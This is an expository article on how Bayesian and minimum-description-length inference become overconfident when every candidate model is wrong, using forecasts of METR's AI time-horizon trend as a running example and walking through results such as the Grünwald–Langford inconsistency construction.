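# Overconfident Bayesian forecasts under misspecified models, and robust updating in forecasts of AI progress

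## Bayesian updating, description length and wrong models

Bayesian inference revises probabilities as data arrive. A forecaster assigns a probability to each of several candidate accounts of how the data come about, then shifts probability towards the accounts that predicted the data well. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, instead picks the account that allows the shortest combined description of the account and the data, with similar results. Both methods consider only a list of accounts fixed beforehand, called the model class. Misspecification means that the process that produces the data is not on this list. It is common in applied work and can leave a forecaster very sure of a poor forecast.

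Forecasts of AI progress show the difficulty. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes with 50% success, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this "time horizon" doubled for leading systems every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A forecaster could read those figures as a steady exponential with some noise, or as growth that is speeding up. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, found that both kinds of curve fit about equally well. Yet the 95% interval for reaching a horizon of 125 human years is June 2031 to October 2033 on the steady curve, and July 2028 to March 2032 on an accelerating one.

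Both curves may be wrong. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fit an S-shaped curve that flattens out, and METR thinks its new set of tasks probably reflects a slightly different trend from the old set. If the forecaster considers only the steady and the accelerating curve, updating will still give them probabilities that add up to one, even if neither describes the real trend.

### One update in numbers

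The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the data, the likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the data, and the posterior is the probability of the hypothesis afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(D) is the sum of likelihood times prior over every hypothesis on the list, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

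In an invented example, a forecaster gives 80% probability to steady growth and 20% to accelerating growth, then checks whether each new leading system more than doubles the previous record. The chance of such a jump is 20% under steady growth and 50% under accelerating growth. (Under a real accelerating curve the chance would rise, which the example ignores.) The next two systems both more than double the previous record.

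| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of two jumps | Product | Posterior | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.032 | 0.39 | 4.97 |
| Accelerating | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.61 | 4.32 |

Two unexpected jumps were enough to overturn a hypothesis that was initially favoured four to one. But the jumps may have come from a change in the test tasks. The table doesn't include that explanation, which in effect gives it a prior of zero, so no amount of data can raise its probability.

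### From probabilities to code lengths

The last column of the table shows the link to minimum description length (MDL). Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that every probability distribution has a corresponding code that describes an outcome of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Every such code also corresponds to a distribution. In its simplest form, MDL picks the hypothesis that minimizes the total bits needed to describe the hypothesis itself and the data with its help.

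*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gets from Bayes' rule to this recipe by taking logarithms:

−log P(H | D) = −log P(D | H) − log P(H) + log P(D)

The final term is the same for every hypothesis, so it cannot affect the choice. The hypothesis with the highest posterior is therefore the one that minimizes the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data given the hypothesis. In the table, the two totals differ by 0.64 bits, so the ratio of the two posteriors is 2^0.64, or about 1.56.

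MDL is more general than Bayesian model selection. When the candidates are whole families of distributions (all straight lines, say, against all parabolas), each family needs a single score. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) shows that MDL coincides formally with standard Bayesian model selection if that score is the family's average likelihood under a prior. MDL also allows other scores. The best known starts from the family member that best fits the data and adds a penalty for the family's flexibility. For example, take the family of all possible coins and two tosses. The best-fitting coin for each outcome gives probability 1 to two heads, 1 to two tails, and 1/4 to each of the two mixed orders. These figures add up to 2.5, so they must be divided by 2.5 to become probabilities, which adds log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3 bits, to the description length of every outcome.

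The complexity penalty depends on more than the number of parameters. Grünwald describes an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt with two psychophysical laws, Stevens's and Fechner's, each with two free parameters. They generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law still fitted better 67% of the time. A forecaster comparing several trend shapes using data on a handful of AI systems should therefore be cautious about favoring one because it fits slightly better.

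The two schools also disagree about what a prior means when every model is wrong. To a strict Bayesian, a prior is a degree of belief. Grünwald objects that a prior over models known to be false then amounts to full belief in something the user knows is false. In MDL the same numbers are a device for getting short codes, so the objection does not apply. He grants that some Bayesian philosophies, such as de Finetti's, also avoid it. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) acknowledges the tension but, like most of the literature, assumes that the user is comfortable with it. The MDL interpretation does not make the forecasts any safer, because Grünwald and Langford (2007) proved in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* that both methods can stay wrong however much data arrives.

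### Measuring how wrong a model is

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast assigned to the outcome that occurred. If an event occurs, a 25% forecast has a log loss of 2 bits and a 50% forecast has a log loss of 1 bit.

Suppose that in the invented example the true chance of a jump is 40%, a figure that neither hypothesis assigns, and that jumps are independent. The average log loss per system is then 1.122 bits for forecasts from the steady hypothesis and 1.000 bits for forecasts from the accelerating hypothesis. Someone who knew the true chance would still have an average loss of 0.971 bits, because the outcomes are random. A model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is its expected log loss above that minimum, which is 0.151 bits for steady growth and 0.029 bits for accelerating growth. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches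 the true distribution.

The pseudo-true model, here accelerating growth, is the member of the model class with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. Grünwald and van Ommen explain in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) that if a posterior settles on any member of the class, it settles on this one. They add that the pseudo-true model is often of no interest in itself. It has the lowest expected log loss in the class, but it may not serve the forecaster's purpose.

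In the example, each new system shifts the posterior towards accelerating growth by 0.122 bits on average. After 500 systems, accelerating growth has an expected lead of about 59 bits, or odds of more than 10¹⁷ to one, after subtracting the 2 bits by which the prior favoured steady growth. By then the forecaster is giving a 50% chance to jumps that happen 40% of the time. A fixed blend of one third steady and two thirds accelerating growth would have given exactly 40%. The forecaster had both models from the start, but updating left steady growth with almost no weight.

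Model averaging, which weights the predictions of several models by their posterior probabilities, generally behaves this way. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) states that when the true model is not among the candidates, the weight ends up on the single candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence. That result applies to very large samples, whereas METR's trend of January 2026 rests on 11 record-setting systems. In the invented example, 11 observations would supply only 1.3 bits of evidence on average, less than the 2 bits in the prior. With so few data the prior still strongly affects the posterior, and a forecaster who ends up nearly certain of one trend has probably assumed that certainty rather than learned it from the data.

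Two further measures compare stated probabilities with outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance occur about 70% of the time. Coverage is how often intervals of a stated probability contain the true value. It matches the stated probability if, for example, 90 out of a hundred 90% intervals contain the true value.

A pseudo-true model can state its average error correctly and still have poor coverage. Grünwald and van Ommen use data in which about half the points scatter around zero and the other half sit exactly at zero, while every model in the class assumes the same scatter everywhere. The pseudo-true model takes the average of the two variances, so its stated mean squared error is correct for the data as a whole, but too low for the scattered points and too high for those at zero. It follows that its 95% intervals contain only 83% of the scattered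 points and all of the points at zero, or 92% overall.

### Where the truth sits in relation to the list

In 1994, Bernardo and Smith sorted these problems into three kinds, using M for the list of models. Yao and colleagues give the definitions in the form that most later work uses.

A problem is M-closed when one of the listed models produced the data but the forecaster does not know which. An example is working out whether a die is fair or loaded when it came from a bag that holds only fair dice and one known type of loaded die. A problem is M-complete when the forecaster can conceive of the true model but leaves it off the list because it is too slow to compute or too hard to communicate, as when an engineer trusts a full airflow simulation but works from a one-line formula. A problem is M-open when the forecaster knows that the true model is not on the list but cannot write it down,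 because they lack the time, the expertise or any workable idea of its form.

*Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that statisticians do not entirely agree on where M-complete stops and M-open begins, and some surveys use M-open for every case in which the true model is missing from the candidates. Statisticians agree more about which case is realistic. *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (2018) puts real problems "just about always in the M-open scenario", and *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) treats the other two cases as simplifications of reality.

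According to *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023), someone who treats an M-complete problem as M-closed will often end up with a biased predictor, and someone who treats an M-open problem as M-complete may waste effort approximating a true model that does not exist. The paper also notes that a simplified model can predict better than the true one when data are limited, so a false model does not necessarily forecast badly.

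The trend in AI time horizons looks M-open. It depends on spending, research ideas, decisions about what to release and METR's choice of tasks, and nobody has a joint probability distribution for all of these. Theorists have to posit a data-generating process to prove anything about large samples, which is why *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* adopts the M-complete view for its proofs. Such results apply to an M-open forecast only by analogy. Scoring models on held-out data avoids naming a true process, but it assumes that future data come from the same distribution as past data, an assumption that *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* calls vital. That assumption is least secure in a forecast that extrapolates a trend, such as a forecast of the horizon in 2030.

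### Three faults that share the name overconfidence

People call a forecast overconfident for at least three reasons, and a repair for one of them can leave the others untouched.

A forecaster can have roughly the right central estimate but understate the spread around it, usually by treating something uncertain as known. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months for the doubling time under steady growth, then warns that all its intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human time for each task as exact. Those times are uncertain, since METR measured people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

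A forecast can put too much weight on one model. Its interval may be sound if that model is true, but the model may be false. In the reanalysis just mentioned, one accelerating curve gives a central date of December 2029 for the 125-year horizon, eighteen months before the 95% interval for steady growth begins. A forecaster who reports only the steady curve leaves that date out. Posterior model weights are also more sensitive to the prior than they look. Yao and colleagues describe a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1, under a prior so wide that it is practically flat. Making that prior ten times wider leaves it just as flat over the plausible values but cuts the model's posterior probability by roughly a factor of ten.

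The centre of a forecast can be biased, in which case more data of the same kind will tighten the interval around the wrong value. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) considers a correction that could lower the 50% horizons of leading systems by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% remains possible. The effect on a forecast depends on which systems' horizons fall. If every horizon fell by 30%, a steady trend with a doubling time of 4.3 months would reach any given level about two months later. If only the newest horizons fell, the slope would change as well, and the error would grow with every year of extrapolation.

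Forecasts can also be biased low. In the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee starts from a record time horizon of about five hours and notes that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making forecasts for software engineering, the employee already thought they were much too conservative. But one low forecast is weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased forecaster will also forecast too low about half the time.

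Poor coverage can result from intervals that are too narrow or centred in the wrong place, and the coverage rate alone does not distinguish the two. With normally distributed errors, 95% intervals drawn at half the correct width contain the truth 67% of the time, and intervals of the correct width centred two standard deviations off contain it 48% of the time. The direction of the misses is more informative, because intervals that are only too narrow miss on both sides, while off-centre intervals miss almost always on the same side. But seeing this pattern takes many separate outcomes, and a single AI trend does not supply them, because one wrong slope pushes the forecasts for 2027, 2028 and 2029 off in the same direction.

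## Theorems on what posteriors do when every model is wrong

A Bayesian forecaster whose models are all wrong still has one guarantee, and it holds for any data whatever. It limits the total log loss. Let the models have prior probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, and let Pⱼ(D) be the probability that model j assigns to the whole sequence of data D. The forecaster's own probability for D is a weighted sum over the models, which cannot be smaller than any one of its terms:

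P(D) = π₁P₁(D) + π₂P₂(D) + … ≥ πⱼPⱼ(D)

Taking minus the logarithm of both ends gives

−log P(D) ≤ −log Pⱼ(D) + log(1/πⱼ)

The left side is the total log loss of a forecaster who predicts each observation by model averaging and updates before the next, because the successive probabilities multiply to P(D). This forecaster's total loss therefore never exceeds model j's by more than log(1/πⱼ), no matter how many observations there are. In the invented example of steady and accelerating growth, accelerating growth had a prior of 20%, so the gap can be at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Over the two jumps in that example, the total loss was 3.61 bits for the forecaster and 2 bits for the accelerating hypothesis, a gap of 1.61 bits.

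The bound implies that including an unlikely model adds little to a forecaster's total loss. Giving the model a prior of 1% adds at most 0.015 bits if the model proves useless, and keeps the total loss within 6.6 bits of the model's own if it proves to be the best.

But the bound compares the forecaster only with models on the list. If the true chance of a jump is 40%, the accelerating hypothesis loses 0.029 bits more per system than a 40% forecast would, and the forecaster can keep losing at that rate indefinitely without violating the bound. The bound also applies only to log loss. Grünwald and van Ommen consider standard Bayes "just fine" for a user whose goal is log loss, and criticize it for other uses, such as predicting with small squared error.

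When a model has a continuous parameter, any exact value of it has prior probability zero, so the bound has to use a small range of values around the best one. With more data, smaller differences between values matter, and the range has to shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. A smaller range has less prior probability, but this adds only about 3.3 bits per parameter to the bound for each hundredfold increase in data.

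### Where the posterior settles

The other reassuring results concern the posterior itself. With a short list of models and independent observations from one fixed process, the law of large numbers is enough to show that the posterior eventually concentrates on the pseudo-true model.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior for a parameter ends up inside a set of values that depends on the model, the prior and the actual distribution of the data. This set holds only the true value when the model is correct, but it may hold several values when the model is wrong, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles into a fixed distribution over them. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), he gave conditions for convergence to a single value and found that exponential models, which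 include the normal and Poisson families, converge this way under mild assumptions. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, note that the pseudo-true model in such a family has the same mean as the true distribution, so a forecaster who fits a Poisson model to counts that are not Poisson will still learn the right average.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the theory to much larger model classes, including classes of whole curves. Their main theorem has two principal conditions. First, the prior must put probability of at least e^(−Lnε²) on models within a distance ε of the pseudo-true model, measured by KL divergence, where n is the number of observations and L is some constant. Second, the class must be simple enough that at most e^(nε²) convex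 sets, each distinguishable from the pseudo-true model using the data, can cover the models further away. If both conditions hold as ε shrinks at a suitable rate, the posterior probability of everything beyond a fixed multiple of ε from the pseudo-true model goes to zero. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, so the second condition can involve distributions outside the model class.

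Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a forecaster who fits a trend with a suitable prior on the curve can converge on the right curve even after wrongly assuming that the errors are normal.

Being wrong about the shape of the trend is worse, because the pseudo-true model depends on where the data lie. Suppose that a time horizon has doubled t + 0.1t² times by t years after 2019, and that a forecaster fits only straight lines to many systems spread evenly over the first six years. The pseudo-true line is 1.6t − 0.6, which rises by 1.6 doublings a year, while the true curve is rising by 2.2 a year when the data end. Five years after that, the line gives 17.0 doublings and the curve 23.1, so the forecast horizon is too short by a factor of nearly 70. More systems from the same six years would only make the forecaster more confident in that line.

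### Intervals with the right centre and the wrong width

Even where the posterior settles on a useful value, its width can mislead. For a correct and smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem establishes that the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose 95% intervals have 95% coverage. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved a version for wrong models. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value under which the data are most probable. But its spread no longer matches how much that estimate would vary from one dataset to another:

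Posterior covariance ≈ V⁻¹ / n

Actual covariance of the estimate ≈ V⁻¹ Λ V⁻¹ / n

V is the curvature of the expected log loss at the pseudo-true value, and it measures how quickly forecasts get worse as the parameter moves away from that value. Λ is the covariance, under the true data-generating process, of the score, which is the slope of one observation's log-likelihood. Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich covariance because Λ sits between two copies of V⁻¹. The two expressions agree if the model is correct, because Λ then equals V, but they can differ if the model is wrong.

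Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a model that assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is σ². Here V is 1 and Λ is σ². The 95% posterior interval for the mean has half-width 1.96/√n, but 95% coverage requires 1.96σ/√n. At σ = 10 the coverage is about 16%, so a forecaster using the model would be too confident. At σ = 0.5 it is 99.99%, so the forecaster would be too cautious.

Estimating the variance from the data would repair that example, but it does not repair a model that treats related errors as independent. Suppose each error has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, 0.64 with the one after that, 0.512 with the third, and so on. In a long series, the variance of the mean then exceeds the value for independent errors by a factor of

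1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 1 + 2 × 4 = 9

The true standard error is three times what the forecaster calculates. A nominal 95% interval therefore reaches only 1.96/3, or 0.65, true standard errors either side of the estimate, and covers the true mean about 49% of the time. Collecting more data does not improve the coverage, because the calculated and true standard errors both shrink as one over the square root of n and their ratio stays at three.

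Errors in time horizons are unlikely to be independent either, because METR tests successive systems on many of the same tasks, so a wrong estimate of how long one task takes people can shift several horizons together. The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration of how much assuming independence can matter.

A model with the correct means, variances and correlations can still give unreliable intervals. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) examines replacing a complicated distribution with a normal one that has the correct means and covariances. The posterior then concentrates around the true parameter at the best possible rate, but its intervals need not have the stated coverage, even with unlimited data.

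### Choosing between equally wrong models

Posterior probabilities of whole models can behave much more erratically than intervals for a parameter. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, give the example of a forecaster who considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time or that it lands heads 60% of the time. The hypotheses are equally wrong, and the forecaster gives each a prior of one half. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. A surplus of 12 heads over tails raises the probability of the 60% hypothesis above 99%.

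A surplus of that size in either direction is normal in 1,000 tosses. Yang and Zhu calculate that the posterior stays between 1% and 99% in only 27% of datasets with 1,000 tosses, and in 0.9% of datasets with a million. As the number of tosses goes to infinity, the forecaster becomes certain of a bias towards heads in half of datasets and towards tails in the other half, though the data contain no evidence for preferring either.

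This happens because the log-likelihood ratio is a random walk. Each observation adds a random step, and when the models are equally wrong the average step is zero, so nothing pulls the walk back towards even odds. Its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of observations. Suppose the steps have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). After 400 observations, the log-likelihood ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5 × 20 = 10 nats. With equal priors, one model's probability exceeds 95% once the log-likelihood ratio is more than ln 19, or 2.94 nats, from zero, which happens in about 77% of datasets.

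The guarantee on log loss still holds. A forecaster who is sure of either hypothesis about the coin loses the same 0.029 bits per toss, so choosing the "wrong" one does not make the next forecast worse. Such certainty does harm when someone takes the posterior probability as evidence about the coin, or when two models that fitted the past equally well give different forecasts, as the steady and accelerating trends in AI time horizons do.

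Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties cause similar problems. Yang and Zhu change the lower hypothesis from 40% to 42%, which makes it slightly less wrong than the 60% hypothesis. It gains an average of 0.0074 nats per toss on the 60% hypothesis, with a standard deviation of 0.364 per toss. After 1,000 tosses its expected lead is 7.4 nats with a standard deviation of 11.5, and in 14.8% of datasets the worse hypothesis has a probability above 99%. The expected lead exceeds the standard deviation only after about 2,400 tosses. Strong support for the worse hypothesis occurs in more than 1% of datasets at every length from 36 to 11,611 tosses. Yang and Zhu write that the method becomes "overconfident before it becomes reliable". This does not happen when both hypotheses err in the same direction, as 40% and 42% do.

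Yang and Zhu were trying to explain a puzzle in evolutionary biology. Biologists use DNA to infer the tree of descent connecting a group of species, and Bayesian methods usually give the tree's branches probabilities close to 1. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave a sensible tree a probability of 0.9999 from 739 DNA sites. Later analyses that changed the evolutionary model or the choice of species have produced conflicting trees, each with very high probability.

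To test their explanation, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species whose tree had a very short internal branch, so the true tree was only slightly better than the two alternatives. Some sites evolved faster than others in the simulation, but the analysis used a single rate for all sites. They generated 1,000 datasets at each length.

| Sites in each sequence | Datasets giving the true tree under 1% | Datasets giving a wrong tree over 99% |
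|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 sites made the results worse. The posterior eventually favored the true tree, as the theorems lead one to expect, but a biologist with 10,000 sites would have had no warning that the results were misleading.

The simulation shows that misspecification can cause such errors, but is weaker evidence that it does so in real DNA. A rival explanation is that neighbouring sites influence each other, so the data hold less information than the model assumes. Yang and Zhu reply that this effect should be strongest in protein-coding genes, whereas the more extreme probabilities come from non-coding DNA. They claim only that polarised model selection "may be a major factor".

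Adding the fair coin to the list of models solves the coin example, so a defender of Bayesian methods can also blame the whole problem on the forecaster for leaving it out. The corresponding fix in biology is to add a tree in which several lineages split at the same moment. Yang and Zhu object that such a tree may be biologically implausible and that the results then depend heavily on its prior. The advice is even harder to follow in an M-open problem, because nobody knows what to add.

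### What makes model probabilities swing

In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) looked for the same behaviour in published research. They call model probabilities overconfident when one model gets nearly all the probability, but a slightly different dataset would have given just as much to another model.

The main example in Oelrich and colleagues' paper is a macroeconomic model by Smets and Wouters, which economists at central banks use as a starting point for their own models. Smets and Wouters compared nine versions of it. One received a probability of 99%, but they continued with their base version, which received 1%. Oelrich and colleagues made 1,000 alternative datasets by resampling blocks of the original time series. In 35% of these datasets, one version received a probability above 99%, but five different versions did so across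 the datasets.

The second case used brain scans from 25 people listening to speech to find which of three brain regions receives the sound signal first. The probability for one region rounded to 1.00, yet a noticeable share of resampled datasets conclusively supported another. Resampling only approximates new data, but in both cases the published probability implied a far more repeatable result than the data supported.

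To find the causes, Oelrich and colleagues derived how much the log Bayes factor varies between datasets. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the data. For two linear regressions that assume the same known error variance σ², when the real error variance is σ*², the result is

Var(log B) = (σ*²/σ²) × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/σ² + ½ × (σ*²/σ²)² × ‖H₁ − H₂‖²

The term ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² is the squared distance between the two models' best approximations to the truth, summed over all observations. Two models that miss the truth on opposite sides are far apart. The random-walk example is such a case. If two fixed forecasts lie half a standard deviation apart, with the truth midway between them, each observation adds a step with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats.

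The quantity ‖H₁ − H₂‖² measures the flexibility that the models do not share. It is small when two regressions have mostly the same variables and large when each has ten variables that the other lacks. In the second case, each regression can fit chance patterns in the data that the other cannot.

The ratio σ*²/σ² exceeds 1 when the models assume too little noise. If the real variance is twice the assumed variance, the first part of the formula doubles and the second part quadruples. A forecaster who ignores measurement error will therefore have both intervals that are too narrow and model probabilities that are too extreme.

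The formula counts against the common advice to cover model uncertainty by comparing a few very different models. Oelrich and colleagues think this works only if the forecaster can also fill the space between them with intermediate models, ideally a continuous range. Comparing one exponential curve with one strongly accelerating curve leaves that space empty.

Their theorems cover only linear regression with normal errors. They could not derive a formula for cases where the error variances are unknown and differ between models, though their numerical experiments pointed to the same three causes. The macroeconomic example also fits the simple version badly, because its nine models differ only in a few fixed settings. A second theorem, which covers several outcomes at once, partly explains this by showing that models that look alike can still disagree sharply about particular combinations of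 outcomes.

Huggins and Miller (2023) also find that model selection can be highly unstable when several wrong models fit about equally well. They propose averaging the model probabilities over many resampled datasets, so that variation between datasets would show up as uncertainty. Tempered posteriors, which give the data less weight, are another proposed remedy.

### Small samples and large model classes

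Most of these theorems describe what happens as the number of observations grows without limit, and don't say how many observations are enough for the limit to be a good approximation. Forecasters of AI progress have few observations, which makes the posterior swing less strongly between models. If the prior is equal on two equally wrong models and each observation typically shifts the log odds between them by 0.5 nats, the posterior puts over 95% on one model in only about 8% of datasets with 11 observations, compared with 77% of datasets with 400.

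The protection is partial, because the prior can push the posterior close to certainty when the data alone would not. In the invented example, steady and accelerating growth are equally wrong if the true chance of a jump is about 34%. With the prior of 80% for steady growth, 22% of datasets with 11 systems leave steady growth above 95%, and another 4% leave accelerating growth above 95%. The forecaster is therefore wrongly sure of one hypothesis about a quarter of the time, and it is usually steady growth, which the prior favoured.

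Correlated errors also make intervals too narrow in short series. With a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring observations, 11 observations contain about as much information about the mean as two independent ones. A nominal 95% interval that assumes independence then covers the mean about 59% of the time, even if the forecaster knows the variance of a single observation exactly.

The theorems may not apply to large model classes at any sample size. Theorems for correct models usually require the prior to give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, measured by KL divergence. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the same condition around the pseudo-true model is not enough when the model is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen add that even the strongest theorems for wrong models need substantially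 stronger conditions than those for correct ones. When a class is too large or too irregular to meet these conditions, the posterior may never concentrate on the pseudo-true model, even if the prior puts substantial weight on it.

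## A proof that Bayes and MDL can stay wrong with unlimited data

Grünwald and Langford built an example in which the posterior never settles on the best model, even if that model starts with half of the prior probability. They presented it at a conference in 2004 and published the full analysis in 2007. The example concerns classification, or predicting a yes-or-no label, such as whether an email is spam, from the features of each case. A classifier is a fixed rule that outputs one label for each case, and its error rate is the share of new cases it labels wrongly.

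### Turning classifiers into probability models

Bayes' rule needs hypotheses that assign probabilities to data, and a classifier only outputs labels. Grünwald and Langford use a standard conversion, which assumes that each classifier errs at some constant rate θ whatever the input. The observed label then has probability 1 − θ when the classifier is right and θ when it is wrong. If a classifier errs on a fraction e of m examples, the probability of all the labels is

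θ^(em) × (1 − θ)^(m − em)

This is largest at θ = e, where the labels take mH(e) bits to describe:

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H is 0 for a classifier that never errs, 0.722 for one that errs 20% of the time, and 1 for one that guesses at random. The forecaster doesn't know any classifier's θ in advance, but the extra bits needed to learn it grow only in proportion to log m.

The assumption of a constant error rate is false in the example because some inputs are harder than others. It looks harmless, though, because the pseudo-true model combines the classifier that errs least with its actual error rate. A posterior that concentrated on this model would therefore identify the best classifier and give the correct error rate.

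### One good classifier and infinitely many bad ones

Each input is an infinite string of bits, and classifier j outputs bit j. Classifier 0 is the good one, with error rate μ, here 20%. All the others are bad and share a higher error rate μ′, here 35%.

A fair coin flip sets each example's label, and a second random draw makes the example hard with probability 70% and easy otherwise. Every bad classifier is right on all easy examples. On hard examples, each bad classifier is right with probability one half, independently of the others, so its overall error rate is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. The good classifier errs on 20% of easy examples and 20% of hard ones.

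The prior can give the good classifier any fixed probability, such as one half. It must spread the rest over the bad classifiers with a heavy tail, so that the probability of classifier k falls only slightly faster than 1/k. One such prior sorts the bad classifiers into batches of 2, 4, 8 and so on, gives batch a the fraction 1/(a(a + 1)) of the remaining probability, and divides that equally among the batch's 2^a members. Identifying a member of batch a then takes a + log₂(a(a + 1)) bits, where the second term is comparatively small.

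### Why a lucky fit costs so little

After m examples, about 0.7m have been hard, and any particular bad classifier has got all of those right with probability 2^(−0.7m). This probability is tiny, but the list of bad classifiers is infinite. On average, about one of the first 2^(0.7m) has a perfect record, and searching slightly further down the list makes finding one almost certain. With 1,000 examples, the search covers about 5 × 10²¹⁰ classifiers.

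Under the heavy-tailed prior, identifying a classifier that far down the list takes about log₂ 2^(0.7m) = 0.7m bits. Encoding the labels then takes no bits, because the classifier has been right on every easy example too. The good classifier takes almost no bits to identify, but encoding its errors takes 0.722 bits per example.

| For large m | Good classifier | Lucky bad classifier |
|---|---|---|
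| Bits per example to identify it | 0 | 0.700 |
| Bits per example for the labels | 0.722 | 0 |
| Total bits per example | 0.722 | 0.700 |
| Error rate on past examples | 20% | 0% |
| Error rate on new examples | 20% | 35% |

The log posterior odds therefore move against the good classifier by about 0.02 bits per example. A forecaster who selects the classifier with the highest posterior (maximum a posteriori, or MAP) or the shortest description (MDL) ends up with one that has an estimated error rate near zero and a true error rate of 35%.

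A classifier that has fitted the data by luck has an even chance of failing on each further hard example, so it soon makes errors. But the list always contains others, further down, that have fitted the larger dataset by luck, and the comparison in the table also applies to them. Grünwald and Langford prove that, for all large m, MAP and MDL select a bad classifier with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−2√m).

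The dataset must be large because the margin is only 0.02 bits per example. With half the prior on the good classifier and the rest on the batches described above, the terms in the table give a perfectly lucky classifier a lead of about 22 bits after 1,000 examples. The small extra term in the prior reduces that lead by about 19 bits, and chance variation in the numbers of errors and hard examples typically moves the comparison by 29 bits in either direction. The lucky classifier wins in roughly half of datasets of that size and in about 98% of datasets with 10,000 examples. It needs less data to win when the gap in quality between the good and bad classifiers is smaller. If the bad classifiers err 25% of the time, with half of all examples hard, the margin is 0.22 bits per example and a lucky one wins in roughly four-fifths of datasets with 100 examples.

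### Averaging instead of selecting

A full Bayesian averages over the classifiers instead of selecting one, then predicts the more likely label. Independent errors might cancel in the average, so Grünwald and Langford changed the example for this case.

Now 40% of examples are hard, and every classifier, including the good one, is right on those half the time. The good classifier is always right on easy examples, so its overall error rate is still 20%. The bad classifiers all err on the same small share of easy examples, up to about 9.8%. At that limit, a bad classifier that by chance got every hard example right has erred on 0.6 × 9.8%, or 5.9%, of past data. Identifying it takes 0.4 bits per example and encoding the labels takes H(0.059) = 0.322 bits, for a total of 0.722 bits, the same as for the good classifier. If the share of joint failures is any smaller, the bad classifier takes fewer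 bits than the good one.

Averaging cannot remove errors that nearly all the classifiers with posterior weight make together. In the limiting case, these classifiers have an estimated error rate of about 5.9%, but the averaged prediction has a true error rate of about 25.9%, compared with 20% for the good classifier. Grünwald and Langford suspect, but have not proved, that full Bayes can do as badly as MAP and MDL.

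### How bad it can get

For MAP and MDL, the construction works whenever μ′ is below H(μ)/2, because the lucky classifier needs 2μ′ bits per example and the good one needs H(μ). At μ = 20%, the limit on μ′ is 36.1%, which is 16.1 percentage points above μ and the largest gap the construction allows.

*Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) gives the exact worst-case error rate for MDL, which is 1 − 2^(−H(μ)), or 39.4% at μ = 20%. In its construction, each bad classifier errs independently with probability μ′ on every example, with no division into easy and hard examples. A bad classifier therefore has a perfect record on m examples with probability (1 − μ′)^m, and identifying one that does takes −log₂(1 − μ′) bits per example. At μ′ = 35% that is 0.62 bits, which widens the bad classifier's margin over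 the good one from 0.02 bits per example to 0.10.

They also proved that MDL's limiting error can't be any higher than this, whatever the data-generating process or prior. If the good classifier does better than chance, MDL does too. But the ratio of MDL's error rate to the best classifier's can grow without limit as the best error rate approaches zero. When the best classifier errs on 1% of examples, MDL can end up erring on 5.4%.

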